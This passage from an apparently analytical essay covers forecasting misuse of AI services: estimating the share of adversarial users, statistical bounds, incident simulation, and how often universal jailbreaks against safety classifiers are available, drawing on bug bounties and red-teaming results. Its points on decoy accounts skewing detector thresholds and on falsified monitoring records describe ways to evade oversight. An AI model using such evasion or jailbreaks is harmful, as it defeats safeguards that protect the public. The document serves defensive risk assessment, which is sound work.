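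Anthropic's check of chats by about 50,000 contractors, described earlier, found no clearly concerning misuse. If the screening missed nothing, the rule of three implies that at most about one in 17,000 contractors was adversarial. That limit doesn't apply to the public, because contractors are paid and identifiable, and have much more to lose.

A cheaper way to estimate the number of missed users is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group, and see how many of that group have marks. A developer can replace the two catches with two detectors that use different evidence, such as one that reads requests and one that examines payment and login details. If the first finds A adversarial accounts, the second finds B, and both find M of the same ones, then

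estimated total = A × B / M

M/B, the fraction of the second detector's finds that the first also caught, estimates the first detector's sensitivity. Dividing A by that sensitivity gives the estimated total. If the first detector finds 600 accounts and the second finds 300, the estimate depends entirely on how many accounts both found.

| Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | True total |
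|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 720 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 240 | 660 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 800 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The first row shows what independent detectors would find on average. In the second, the detectors tend to catch the same users, which makes the estimate too low. This can happen even when neither detector influences the other. Suppose 500 of the adversarial users are careless and 500 are careful. The first detector catches 90% of the careless ones and 30% of the careful ones, and the second catches 50% and 10%. The first then finds 600 users and the second finds 300, with 240 found by both, as in the second row. Most of those 240 are careless, so the overlap makes each detector appear to catch a larger share of adversarial users than it does.

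If the developer could tell the groups apart, it could apply the formula to each and get the right answer of 500 for both. But it will usually know too little about the careful users to do so. The most careful ones, whom neither detector could catch, don't affect A, B or M, so the estimate leaves them out completely.

In the third row, the detectors tend to catch different users, which makes the estimate too high. One detector might specialise in malware and the other in fraud. The developer can also cause this problem by banning an account as soon as one detector finds it, before the other can. Running both detectors on the same stored records from before any bans avoids this.

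These errors matter more than random variation, which would move the estimate of 1,000 by only about 80 either way if the detectors were independent. The dependence in the second row lowers the estimate by 250. A third detector would help the developer check whether any two detectors are dependent, though careful users might evade all three.

Reviewers also have to confirm that flagged accounts are adversarial before counting them. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign accounts and their errors are independent, each will flag about 100,000 benign accounts, and both will flag about 100 of the same ones. Putting the unconfirmed flags into the formula would give an estimate of about 36 million adversarial accounts.

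For AI services, dependence between detectors will more often make estimates too low than too high, because users careless enough to trigger one detector tend to trigger others too. A developer can therefore treat the capture-recapture estimate as a rough minimum if its detectors don't specialise in different kinds of misuse and reviewers have removed the false positives.

### What a count of bans can reveal

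In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They selected accounts with enough detail to match, so the 832 are only some of the accounts banned for cyber misuse that year.

The data are useful for describing known attackers. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware and 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). About 80% used the coding agent Claude Code. A developer could use these proportions to choose more realistic test requests or decide which products most need an audit.

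The 832 accounts can't be converted into an adversarial share because Guru and colleagues don't give the total number of accounts banned for cyber misuse or the number of active accounts, and they have no estimate of how many attackers went unnoticed. If the bans were correct, the service had at least 832 accounts engaged in cyber misuse over the year, but without the number of active accounts, that minimum does little to narrow the range for ε. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026 is no better as a numerator, for the reasons given earlier.

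Trends in the data are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They conclude that the population of attackers using AI is growing and becoming more dangerous, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. The evidence for danger is stronger than the evidence for growth, because the share can rise without any increase in the number of attackers. For example, if each half had 137 riskier accounts, their share would rise from 33% to 56% when the number of low-risk accounts fell from 279 to 108, which could happen because a detector stopped flagging minor offenders.

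The scores also can't be used as success rates. They add up points for the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible impact, so an account can score highly even if nobody was harmed. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Multiplying the number of high-risk accounts by an average harm would therefore give a meaningless result.

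The most dangerous users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used. The group with the highest possible risk score, which had used Claude Code to break into government and other targets in several countries, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because it had built software that let the model carry out most stages of an attack by itself. A detector that ranks accounts by the number of suspicious techniques could therefore place a similar group well below the highest-scoring stratum, and an audit's reviewers read only a small fraction of the accounts in those lower strata.

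A count of bans helps estimate ε only if the developer breaks it down by type of misuse and also publishes the number of accounts active in the same period, the results of a random audit, and some measure of how many adversarial accounts its detectors miss. Few outsiders will have all of this for a service they want to assess, and even the developer's own estimate may span a factor of ten or more, so the forecast must use a range for ε.

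## Bounding the forecast when the adversarial share is unknown

In the invented example, the audit estimated that 900 accounts were adversarial but could not rule out that the detector had missed nearly 100,000 more. Even when the adversarial share ε is this uncertain, a developer can calculate how large the total harm could be for any given ε, and how large ε would have to be before that total became unacceptable. Both calculations start from Peter Huber's contamination model.

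### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 Huber described data that are mostly sound with the formula

observed distribution = (1 − ε)F + εG

Here F is a distribution that the analyst knows at least approximately, and G may be any distribution. For an AI service, F describes the benign accounts and G the adversarial ones. This is the same mixture as before, but with no assumption about what the adversarial accounts do. They may each send ten requests or a million, and those requests may all fail or all succeed.

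Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, traces the subject to an argument about how to measure the spread of measurement errors. In 1914 Arthur Eddington recommended using their average absolute size. Ronald Fisher objected that the root of the average squared error was 12% more efficient if the errors followed a normal distribution. John Tukey later pointed out that Eddington's method is better if between 0.2% and 50% of the errors come from a normal distribution three times as wide. Two such errors in 1,000 are therefore enough to reverse Fisher's conclusion, and Huber puts the usual rate of gross errors in real data at 1% to 10%.

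Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point, a measure of how much bad data an estimate can tolerate. Donoho and Huber later gave a version for finite samples. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, describe the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of the values whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

Suppose five accounts send 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 requests in a month. The mean and the median are both 100. If the last account sends a million requests instead, the mean rises to 200,076 and the median stays at 100. Changing one account can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five here and approaches zero in large samples. Changing two accounts can't move the median outside the range from 80 to 120, but changing three can move it any distance. The median's breakdown point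 is therefore three in five here and approaches one half in large samples.

Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, considers Huber's model too narrow as a general theory, but thinks it captures the most important ways in which data depart from the ideal. The model leaves out small errors that affect every value, for example, but this matters little for a misuse forecast because the harm comes from a few accounts that behave very differently from the rest.

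### Why a robust estimate would delete the harm

Statisticians use the median when they want to learn about F and regard G as a nuisance. A risk forecaster wants to know how much harm comes from G, and the median would remove that information.

About 49 of the 100 million accounts in the example obtain a harmful response. The median account obtains none, and would still obtain none if 49 million accounts succeeded. A trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values before averaging. Discarding even the top one in a million would remove 100 accounts, including all 49 that succeeded, and the estimate would be zero, the same as for a service with no adversarial users.

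Huber's informal definition of robustness is that uncertain parts of the evidence should never have an overriding influence on the conclusions. In a misuse forecast, nearly all the harm lies in the uncertain part, so giving that part less influence would lower the forecast without reducing the actual harm.

Huber does not recommend robust estimates for every problem. With a large sample and a lot of contamination, an analyst may have enough data to learn about the contaminated part, and could do better by modelling the mixture. The 1,000 adversarial accounts in the example are enough to study, but a trial release to 10,000 people would probably include none, in which case the developer would learn nothing about G.

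### The worst case for a given share

Suppose a benign account causes harm μ on average and no account can cause more than M. Whatever G is, the average harm from adversarial accounts can't exceed M, so

average harm per account ≤ (1 − ε)μ + εM

The two sides are equal if every adversarial account causes the maximum harm. Multiplying by the number of accounts gives the largest possible total.

If the developer measures harm by the number of harmful responses and allows each account 1,000 requests a month, M is 1,000. With μ at zero and ε at one in 100,000, the worst case is a million harmful responses a month, which is 20,000 times the forecast of 50.

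Without a cap on M, the average harm has no finite bound, however small ε is. If each adversarial account causes harm of B/ε, these accounts add ε × B/ε = B to the average, because they make up a fraction ε of the total. B can be any number, so the average can be arbitrarily large. This is why the mean has a breakdown point of zero in large samples.

The developer therefore has to define harm so that the amount per account has a cap. A limit on requests caps the number of harmful responses per account. If an incident is defined as an account getting at least one useful harmful answer, each account counts at most once, so the cap M is 1. Harm measured in money or lives has no such practical cap. A single account used to help start a pandemic could cause more harm than all the others combined, and a cap high enough to allow for this would make the bound useless. For these harms, the formula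 can bound the number of incidents, but the developer has to assess the harm per incident separately.

### The break-even share

The break-even share is the adversarial share at which forecast incidents reach the number the developer is prepared to tolerate:

break-even share = tolerated incidents ÷ (accounts × fraction of adversarial accounts that succeed)

Suppose the developer tolerates ten incidents a month, counting each account that gets a harmful answer as one incident. The fraction of adversarial accounts that succeed is 1.8% under one of the two Beta distributions considered earlier and 4% under the other. The worst case is 100%, which could happen if a universal jailbreak spread to every adversarial user.

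| Adversarial accounts that succeed | Break-even number of accounts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 550 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 4% | 250 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 in 10 million |

The developer can calculate all of this without knowing ε. It can then check whether it can rule out an ε this large, which is often easier than estimating ε.

In the example's audit, reviewers estimated that between about 750 and 1,050 of the flagged accounts were adversarial. Even if the detector missed nobody, that is more than any number in the table. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or tolerate more incidents, and a more precise estimate of ε would help it little. It can also use the formula to set a target for its safeguards. With 1,000 adversarial accounts and a limit of ten incidents, at most 1% of those accounts can succeed.

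Showing that the share is below break-even takes far more evidence. By the rule of three, ruling out a share of one in 400,000 would require reviewing 1.2 million random accounts without finding an adversarial user, and ruling out one in 10 million would require reviewing 30 million.

Rough evidence is enough when the developer can tolerate many incidents. Suppose it would accept 8,000 incidents a month of some minor misuse, with the same 4% success rate and the same audit results. The break-even number would then be 200,000 accounts. The audit's upper limit is about 101,000, including the flagged accounts, so reading only 3,000 unflagged accounts would be enough to rule out reaching the break-even number.

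A developer that can't rule out the break-even share may still think it unlikely. Bayesian statisticians express such an opinion as a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before seeing new evidence, which they then update. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, apply Huber's formula to the prior. They mix the stated prior with a small weight on some other distribution and calculate how far the conclusion can change as that distribution varies. The ε in their title refers to the possible error in the prior, not the share of adversarial users.

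Suppose the developer puts the chance that the share is above break-even at 1%, but gives a 5% weight to any other prior. The prior chance then lies between 0.95% and 5.95%. The developer then obtains evidence that is five times as likely if the share is below break-even as if it is above. The stated prior now gives a chance of 0.20%, but the full range is 0.19% to 1.25%. Because the event was so unlikely to begin with, a modest doubt about the prior raises the upper end to about six times the stated result. A developer that reported only the 0.20% would hide how much it depended on the prior.

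### When the monitoring data may be false

Adversarial users have good reason to distort the records a developer relies on. They can make their accounts look ordinary or create decoys that waste reviewers' time. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) shows what an analyst can still conclude when at most a known fraction λ of the records is wrong.

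If a fraction q of the records show some property, the true fraction lies between

q − λ and q + λ

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski call this corrupted sampling. They also derive a narrower range for what they call contaminated sampling, in which errors occur independently of the true values:

(q − λ)/(1 − λ) to q/(1 − λ)

They illustrate both with a US household survey. Income data were missing or incomplete for at most 12.1% of households, and the Census Bureau filled the gaps with its own estimates. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000 in 1989. If the gaps were unrelated to income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. If the gaps could have been related to income in any way, the true share was between 39.4% and 63.6%.

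A developer has to use the wider range, because false records are most likely on the accounts of users with something to hide. Suppose its records show that 30 accounts got harmful answers, and it believes at most 1,000 accounts have false records. The true number is then between zero and 1,030. If it also knows that users hide successes but never fake them, the lower limit rises to 30 and the upper limit stays at 1,030.

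The abstract of *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) mentions finite bounds on the mean under contaminated sampling. These bounds are compatible with the proof that no finite bound exists without a cap, because the two results have different starting points. Horowitz and Manski start from observed data and ask what the clean part could look like. The lowest possible mean comes from discarding the top fraction λ of the values, and the highest from discarding the bottom fraction λ. The proof about B starts from the clean part and considers what data could appear. A forecast made before release is like the proof in this respect, because none of the data exist yet.

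Even with observed data, an upper bound on the mean requires a cap on harm if the errors may be related to the truth. Under corrupted sampling, the true harm behind each wrong record could be any amount, so the upper bound again includes a term λM.

Horowitz and Manski argue that every robust method relies on an upper limit on the share of bad data, stated or not. A breakdown point of one half is reassuring only if you believe fewer than half of the values are bad. They therefore prefer stating the limit openly and reporting a range to giving a single estimate whose error could be of any size. I find this persuasive for misuse forecasts, where ε is usually the least certain input. But monitoring data can't supply the limit, because a well-falsified record looks like an honest one. The developer has to get it elsewhere, for example by hiring people to pose as attackers and checking how many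 of their accounts leave accurate records.

False records can also make a detector less sensitive. Suppose it flags any account whose suspicion score is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Among 10,000 accounts, benign scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold is 16. If ten decoy accounts score 1,000 each, the mean rises to 11 and the standard deviation to about 31, which raises the threshold to about 105. Other adversarial accounts could then score 100 without being flagged.

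Robust statistics is the right tool here because the developer is trying to describe the benign accounts. The developer can replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a scaled version of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. The ten decoys would then barely move the threshold.

However, the MAD falls to zero when more than half of the values are identical. In an example from Davies and Gather, five of eleven values are 1.3, so changing one of the others to 1.3 reduces the MAD to zero. Monitoring data contain many identical values, since most accounts never send a suspicious request. If the score were the number of such requests, the median and the MAD would both be zero without any interference, and the detector would flag every account that had sent even one. Developers should therefore check how a robust method behaves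 on their own data before relying on its stated breakdown point.

### Attackers who see the data first

In Huber's model, the attacker is oblivious, meaning that they choose G before anyone draws the data. A real attacker might be adaptive and look at the data first, for instance by studying leaked records of ordinary use, and then decide what to add. In this literature, "adaptive" means only that the attacker sees the sample, not that they respond to new safeguards.

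Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that an adaptive attacker, who sees the data before corrupting it, has little more power than an oblivious one, who does not. Any method that works on n data points against an oblivious attacker will do almost exactly as well against an adaptive attacker who corrupts the same fraction of a larger sample, provided the method is run on n points chosen at random from that sample after the corruption.

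Blanc and Valiant show that a random mixture of oblivious attacks, which are chosen before seeing the data, can imitate any adaptive attack closely enough, provided that the method is given only a random part of the data. They explain the idea with an attacker who may change half of a set of fair coin tosses. After seeing the tosses, the attacker changes whichever result is less common, so that all of them match. No single distribution chosen in advance would produce data that are sometimes all heads and sometimes all tails. But an oblivious attacker could choose between "all heads" and "all tails" at random beforehand, and the data would look the same.

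Keeping a dataset secret adds little protection, so a developer should put more effort into choosing audit accounts at random, preferably after the month's records are complete, than into hiding what the records contain.

The sample size that guarantees this equivalence grows with the fourth power of n, so for n = 1,000 it would be on the order of a trillion data points or more, far more than the number of accounts on any service. That size is enough for every possible method, and a particular method may need much less, but Blanc and Valiant also prove that some increase is unavoidable. One of their examples is estimating how many different values a population contains. If there could be up to m values, this takes roughly √m data points when an oblivious attacker deletes some of the data, and roughly m when an adaptive attacker does.

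*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) shows a gap for another standard problem, testing the mean of a population. The gap remains even if the attacker can only add data, the case closest to Huber's model. There is strong evidence that the gap disappears for methods that run in a reasonable time, so it may matter little in practice.

The guarantee also depends on how many values the attacker can choose from. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a problem with infinitely many possible values. A finite sample is enough to solve it against an oblivious attacker who adds data, but no amount of data is enough against an adaptive one. They call the problem "somewhat contrived". It doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant's result, because the sample size in that result grows with the number of possible values.

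The theorem's most important limit for forecasting is that it compares attackers who control the same fraction of the data, ε, and doesn't determine how large ε is. An attacker who opens another thousand accounts raises ε, and random sampling won't bring it back down. The theorem also concerns the accuracy of estimates, so it can't bound the harm that attackers do or predict how they will react when a safeguard changes.

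### Narrowing the worst case

Worst-case bounds can be too loose to guide a decision. If we assume that every adversarial account could succeed, ten such accounts in 100 million are enough to reach the limit, and no large service could rule out ten. Every model would fail such a test, including one much safer than the rest.

The remedy is to put plausible limits on G. *Any* distribution includes many that nobody expects, such as one in which every curious hobbyist has a perfect jailbreak. The developer has tested its model, and the results probably describe most attackers, even if they don't describe all of them. Let δ be the largest fraction of adversarial accounts that the tests might fail to describe. If 4% of the others succeed, and all of the undescribed ones might, then

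fraction that succeed ≤ (1 − δ) × 4% + δ × 100%

This applies Huber's formula a second time, within the adversarial group.

| δ | Highest fraction that succeed | Most incidents from 1,000 adversarial accounts | Break-even number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 40 | 250 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 50 | 202 |
| 10% | 13.6% | 136 | 74 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 10 |

Allowing for one unforeseen attacker in 100 lowers the break-even number only from 250 to 202. Most of the bound's looseness comes from making no assumptions about the other 99.

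Economists use bounds in a similar way. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* examines whether free school meals improve children's health, using data that misreport which children receive them. The analysis starts from worst-case bounds of the kind Manski developed, modified to allow for the misreporting, and derives the conclusions that hold under various sets of assumptions. Readers can then see which assumptions each conclusion depends on and accept only the conclusions whose assumptions they believe.

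Statisticians have proposed many limits on the contaminating distribution. Berger and Berliner consider distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, and Moreno, Martinez and Cano discuss fixing some of the probabilities in advance. Such limits are easy to abuse because the mathematically convenient ones may be false. In 1964 Huber assumed that the contamination was symmetric, so that errors in the two directions would cancel out on average, but he later called exact symmetry "repugnant" and contrary to the spirit of robustness. Assuming symmetry would be absurd for misuse, because it would mean that adversarial users prevented harm as often as they caused it. One-sided contamination creates an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a developer with 100 million accounts is no better protected from it than one with 1,000.

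A limit on δ needs evidence too. A long bug bounty in which skilled participants found no universal jailbreak would support a low value. Finding one on a forum would be a reason to raise the value immediately. The developer should choose δ before seeing which value allows the release.

In the example, the developer doesn't need to determine δ, because 1,000 adversarial accounts are too many in every row of the table. The value of δ would matter if better evidence had shown that there were at most 100 such accounts. The service would then stay within its limit of ten incidents if the tests missed one attacker in 100, but might exceed it if they missed one in ten.

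## Forecasting incidents across the whole service

The bounds in the previous section show how bad a month could be. To estimate how likely a bad month is, a developer can simulate thousands of months, randomly varying the number of adversarial accounts and the outcomes of their attempts, and count how often each total number of incidents occurs. As with the break-even share, an incident is an account that gets at least one useful harmful answer during the month.

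Each imaginary month takes five steps:

1. Draw the adversarial share ε from its range of plausible values and multiply it by the number of accounts.
2. Draw an average number of attempts per account, then give each adversarial account its own number.
3. Draw an average chance of success per attempt, then give each account its own chance, for example from a Beta distribution.
4. Decide at random whether a jailbreak that works for many people is in circulation and, if so, which accounts have it.
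5. Simulate every adversarial account's attempts and count the accounts that succeed at least once.

After simulating 10,000 such months, the developer can report the median total, a range that contains 90% or 95% of the totals, and the share of months above any limit it cares about. If some inputs tend to be high together, it should draw them jointly. For example, accounts that make more attempts may belong to more skilled people, and separate draws would then produce too few months in which attempts and skill are both high.

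### If attackers succeed independently

Suppose for now that the inputs are known. There are 1,000 adversarial accounts, each has a 4% chance of success in a month, and no account's success affects another's. The expected number of successful accounts is 40. When many accounts each have a small chance, the monthly count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n successes is

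P(n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

where λ is the expected number. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3, and 95% of months have between 28 and 53 successful accounts. The formula gives a chance of about one in 60 million that a month has 80 or more.

Differences between accounts do not make the total less predictable. If 500 of the accounts had an 8% chance and the other 500 had none, the mean would still be 40 and the variance would fall slightly, from 38.4 to 36.8. The total becomes less predictable when something changes many accounts' chances at once.

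### If many accounts share a jailbreak

A jailbreak posted on a forum can make many accounts succeed in the same month. Suppose that in one month in ten, a shared jailbreak lets 500 of the 1,000 accounts succeed, while the other months still average 40. The overall mean rises from 40 to 86 and the standard deviation from about 6 to about 138, yet a typical month still has about 40 successful accounts. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than they would if the events were independent. The variance is now about 220 times the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal.

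If all N accounts have the same chance p in a given month, but p changes from month to month, the variance of the count is

N × mean of p(1 − p) + N² × variance of p

The first term comes from chance variation in individual accounts, and it matters less as the service grows. If accounts were independent, the standard deviation would be about 15% of the mean for 1,000 accounts and 5% for 10,000. The second term grows as fast as the square of the mean, so adding accounts doesn't average it out. In the example with a shared jailbreak, the standard deviation is about 1.6 times the mean for both 1,000 and 10,000 accounts.

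Even a weak correlation between accounts makes the monthly count much more variable. If the successes of every pair of the 1,000 accounts had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the count would rise from 6 to about 20.

A negative binomial distribution would fit this example badly, although analysts often use one for overdispersed counts because it has an extra parameter for the variance. If it matched the example's mean and variance, it would give about a one in eight chance of a month with no incidents, but such a month would practically never occur here. The example has two kinds of month, and the simulation should include both.

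The same pattern makes a quiet record weak evidence that later months will be quiet. A year has a 28% chance of containing no jailbreak month, and its records would then look like those of a service whose attackers never share anything. A developer that relied on those records would forecast 28 to 53 incidents for the next month, but there would be a one in ten chance that the actual number was about 500. At 95% confidence, 12 quiet months show only that jailbreak months make up less than 22% of all months. The developer would need 29 quiet months to lower that limit to 10%, and by then it would probably have replaced the model and its safeguards.

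### Uncertain inputs and ordinary luck

The developer in the example doesn't know that it has 1,000 adversarial accounts. It estimated about 900 from its audit but couldn't rule out nearly 100,000 more. Suppose it settles on the following ranges and thinks each has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accounts | 800 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
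| Attempts per account per month | 20 | 50 | 125 |
| Mean success per attempt | 0.033% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The middle value for accounts is well above 900 to allow for users the developer's detector missed. The high value is a judgment, since the audit results are consistent with a much larger number. The draws are log-normal, so half the middle value is as likely as double it. For simplicity, all accounts in a simulated month make the same number of attempts, and their chances of success follow the earlier Beta distribution with α = 0.1.

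| Forecast of successful accounts in a month | Median | Range containing 90% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fixed at their middle values | 80 | 65 to 95 |
| Inputs drawn from their ranges | 78 | 16 to 310 |
| The same, with a shared jailbreak in one month in ten | 89 | 17 to 1,000 |

In the last row, half of the adversarial accounts succeed in a jailbreak month. The mean is about 215, more than twice the median, so a forecast that gave only one of them would mislead. About 98% of simulated months exceed the limit of ten incidents used in the previous section.

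Only the range from 65 to 95 comes from chance. The rest of the spread in the second row comes from uncertainty about the inputs. The developer should keep the two separate, because only chance variation averages out over time. With the inputs fixed, 12 months without a shared jailbreak would total about 910 to 1,010. With uncertain inputs, the range is about 200 to 3,700, because if there are really 5,000 adversarial accounts in January, there will probably be about as many in June.

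The simulation therefore needs two loops. The outer loop draws one set of inputs, and the inner loop simulates a whole year with them. Drawing a new ε every month would let high and low values cancel out, making the year look far more predictable than it is. Separating the loops also shows which uncertainty more research could reduce. A better audit would narrow the range for ε, but research couldn't predict which accounts will succeed by chance.

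### How often a working jailbreak is available

The chance of a shared jailbreak was simply an assumption in these examples. A developer can estimate it from two quantities that it has some hope of measuring:

average number of working jailbreaks in circulation = discovery rate × average time to fix

If people discover and share a new jailbreak every 50 days and each lasts five days, the average is 0.1. If the discoveries are independent of one another, the fraction of time with at least one in circulation is

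availability = 1 − e^(−discovery rate × average time to fix)

which is about 9.5%. If the average fix took 45 days, the product would be 0.9 and a jailbreak would be available about 59% of the time. The time to fix has to run from the moment attackers can use the jailbreak until the corrected safeguard is running everywhere, so it includes any period before the developer finds out.

This calculation needs the mean time to fix, because the median can be much lower. Suppose that 80% of fixes take five days and the rest take 60. The median is five days but the mean is 16, and the slow fixes account for three quarters of the time that attackers have a working jailbreak.

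The forecast also depends on how long each jailbreak lasts. If jailbreaks are available 10% of the time and each lasts three days, about 69% of months have one at some point. If each lasts 30 days, only about 19% of months do, but those months are much worse. The simulation should therefore draw a start date, a duration and a speed of spread between accounts for each jailbreak. Duration matters most for harms such as biological weapons, where an attacker may need help for weeks. One window of 36 days would be more useful to that attacker than ten scattered windows of three or four days in a year.

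### Anthropic's forecast and what happened

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes a forecast of this kind for the classifiers that protect its stronger models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if a simple internet search would find it. It also said such jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers at least somewhat worse.

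Anthropic gave several reasons. Red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system to test it, had found few such jailbreaks. Fewer people have a motive to break the classifiers because they cover a narrow set of subjects and researchers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. The company also expected to notice new jailbreaks and fix them quickly, often within one to ten days, and expected each fix to offer some protection against undiscovered jailbreaks.

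The forecast doesn't include a discovery rate, but the formula gives one for any assumed fix time. A public jailbreak would be available one day in ten if new ones appeared about every 95 days and took ten days to fix, or if they appeared about every nine or ten days and took one day to fix. These are very different situations for a security team.

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case in more than six months of a highly effective universal jailbreak being publicly available. It had learned of some privately, through its bug bounty and outside red-teamers, and had fixed all but the most recent. The fixes took longer than it had hoped, but it did not publish how long.

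The record is consistent with the forecast, but any quiet period would have been, because the forecast says "or less". The strength of the record as evidence that the true availability was below one day in ten depends on how long jailbreaks last. The table gives the chance that a 180-day period would contain no public jailbreak if availability were exactly one day in ten.

| Average time to fix | New jailbreaks expected in 180 days | Chance of none |
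|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3.8 | 2% |
| 10 days | 1.9 | 14% |
| 30 days | 0.6 | 48% |

Six months with no known public jailbreak would be good evidence that jailbreaks were available less often than one day in ten if fixes were quick, but little evidence if fixes were slow, because the same availability would then come from fewer, longer episodes. Learning that private fixes were slow therefore makes the public record less reassuring. The figures in the table also hold only if Anthropic would have noticed every public jailbreak. If it would have noticed only half, the chance of seeing none in the middle row rises from 14% to 37%.

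Anthropic had also missed a failure in its own safeguards. It wrote in both documents that it would treat a failure of its output classifiers as somewhat like a period in which universal jailbreaks were available, only worse. In February the biological classifiers were still off for its contractors' traffic, and The Next Web reports that the setting responsible had also switched off logging. In effect, universal jailbreaks had been available to that group 100% of the time since May 2025. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the contractors are not the public, but a simulation of availability should include the developer's mistakes as well as attackers' discoveries.

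### What a developer can observe

A bug bounty shows what skilled people can find when the developer pays them to report it. In Anthropic's program, participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated judge scores the answers. Partial successes earn smaller payments, which keeps people interested, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Because they work on free accounts that the company can monitor, it sees their failed attempts as well as their successes and can in principle calculate discoveries per month of effort.

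The bounty misses jailbreaks that people find but don't report. Someone who expects more money from a criminal buyer, or who wants to use the jailbreak themselves, will not report it. Anthropic raised its top reward from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026. If a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours, that is an increase from $520 to $900 an hour. Anthropic also watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty pays, because that would undermine the programme.

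To find jailbreaks that nobody reports, Anthropic hires firms that search public forums and the dark web. The firms look for universal jailbreaks, markets where people sell them, and access keys stolen from organisations with exemptions. By February they had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right spaces.

They can also turn up jailbreaks that don't work. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026), from a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes continuous discussion of alleged jailbreaks for many AI models, including offers of jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8. An offer doesn't prove that a jailbreak works, because sellers can profit from advertising fakes. A developer that counted every offer as a discovery could greatly overestimate the rate of discoveries, so it has to obtain the jailbreaks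 and test them.

The service's own traffic would give the most direct evidence of how often people discover jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower and more powerful classifiers over stored conversations, partly to measure this rate. By February 2026 it had made this a low priority because the results had not been actionable enough. That may have been sensible for stopping attacks, but it left the discovery rate without its best source of data. The bounty covers only people who report what they find, and forum monitoring covers only people who talk about it, so both miss careful attackers who do neither.

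Jailbreaks known only to the developer and a tester also belong in the simulation, but not as jailbreaks shared among attackers. If a tester found a weakness that took two months to fix, an attacker could have found it too during that time. Anthropic thinks such a private discovery is unlikely to help an attacker for long, partly because many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may stop several. A forecaster can model these discoveries by giving a few accounts a success rate close to 100% and leaving the rest at their usual rates.

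### Data on discovery

Public data on discovery come mostly from organised tests. In a study with 405 invited red-teamers and more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody found a universal jailbreak for an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. The company then tested another version in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. The quickest needed an estimated 33 hours, and the four averaged 50. The versions differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but 3,000 hours without a discovery did not mean that discovery was practically impossible.

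The 50-hour average leaves out the hours of everyone who failed, so it can't be used as a discovery rate. If another 335 people had each spent ten hours without success, the true average would have been nearly 900 hours per discovery.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, covers a newer system. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. By the rule of three, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about one such attack found per 570 hours. If 100 outsiders each spent 100 hours a month looking, or 10,000 hours in total, they could find up to 18 a month. If they published all of them and each fix took three days, a jailbreak would be available more than 80% of the time. This isn't the expected outcome, but the red-teaming results can't rule it out.

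The effort needed for a successful attack varies greatly between models and between teams. Davies describes the 40-fold increase in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a rise from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another, and calls the time to a successful attack a rough measure. Seven hours is a large improvement, but a determined amateur could find that much time in a weekend. Amateurs are less skilled than AISI's staff and lack some of their advantages. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

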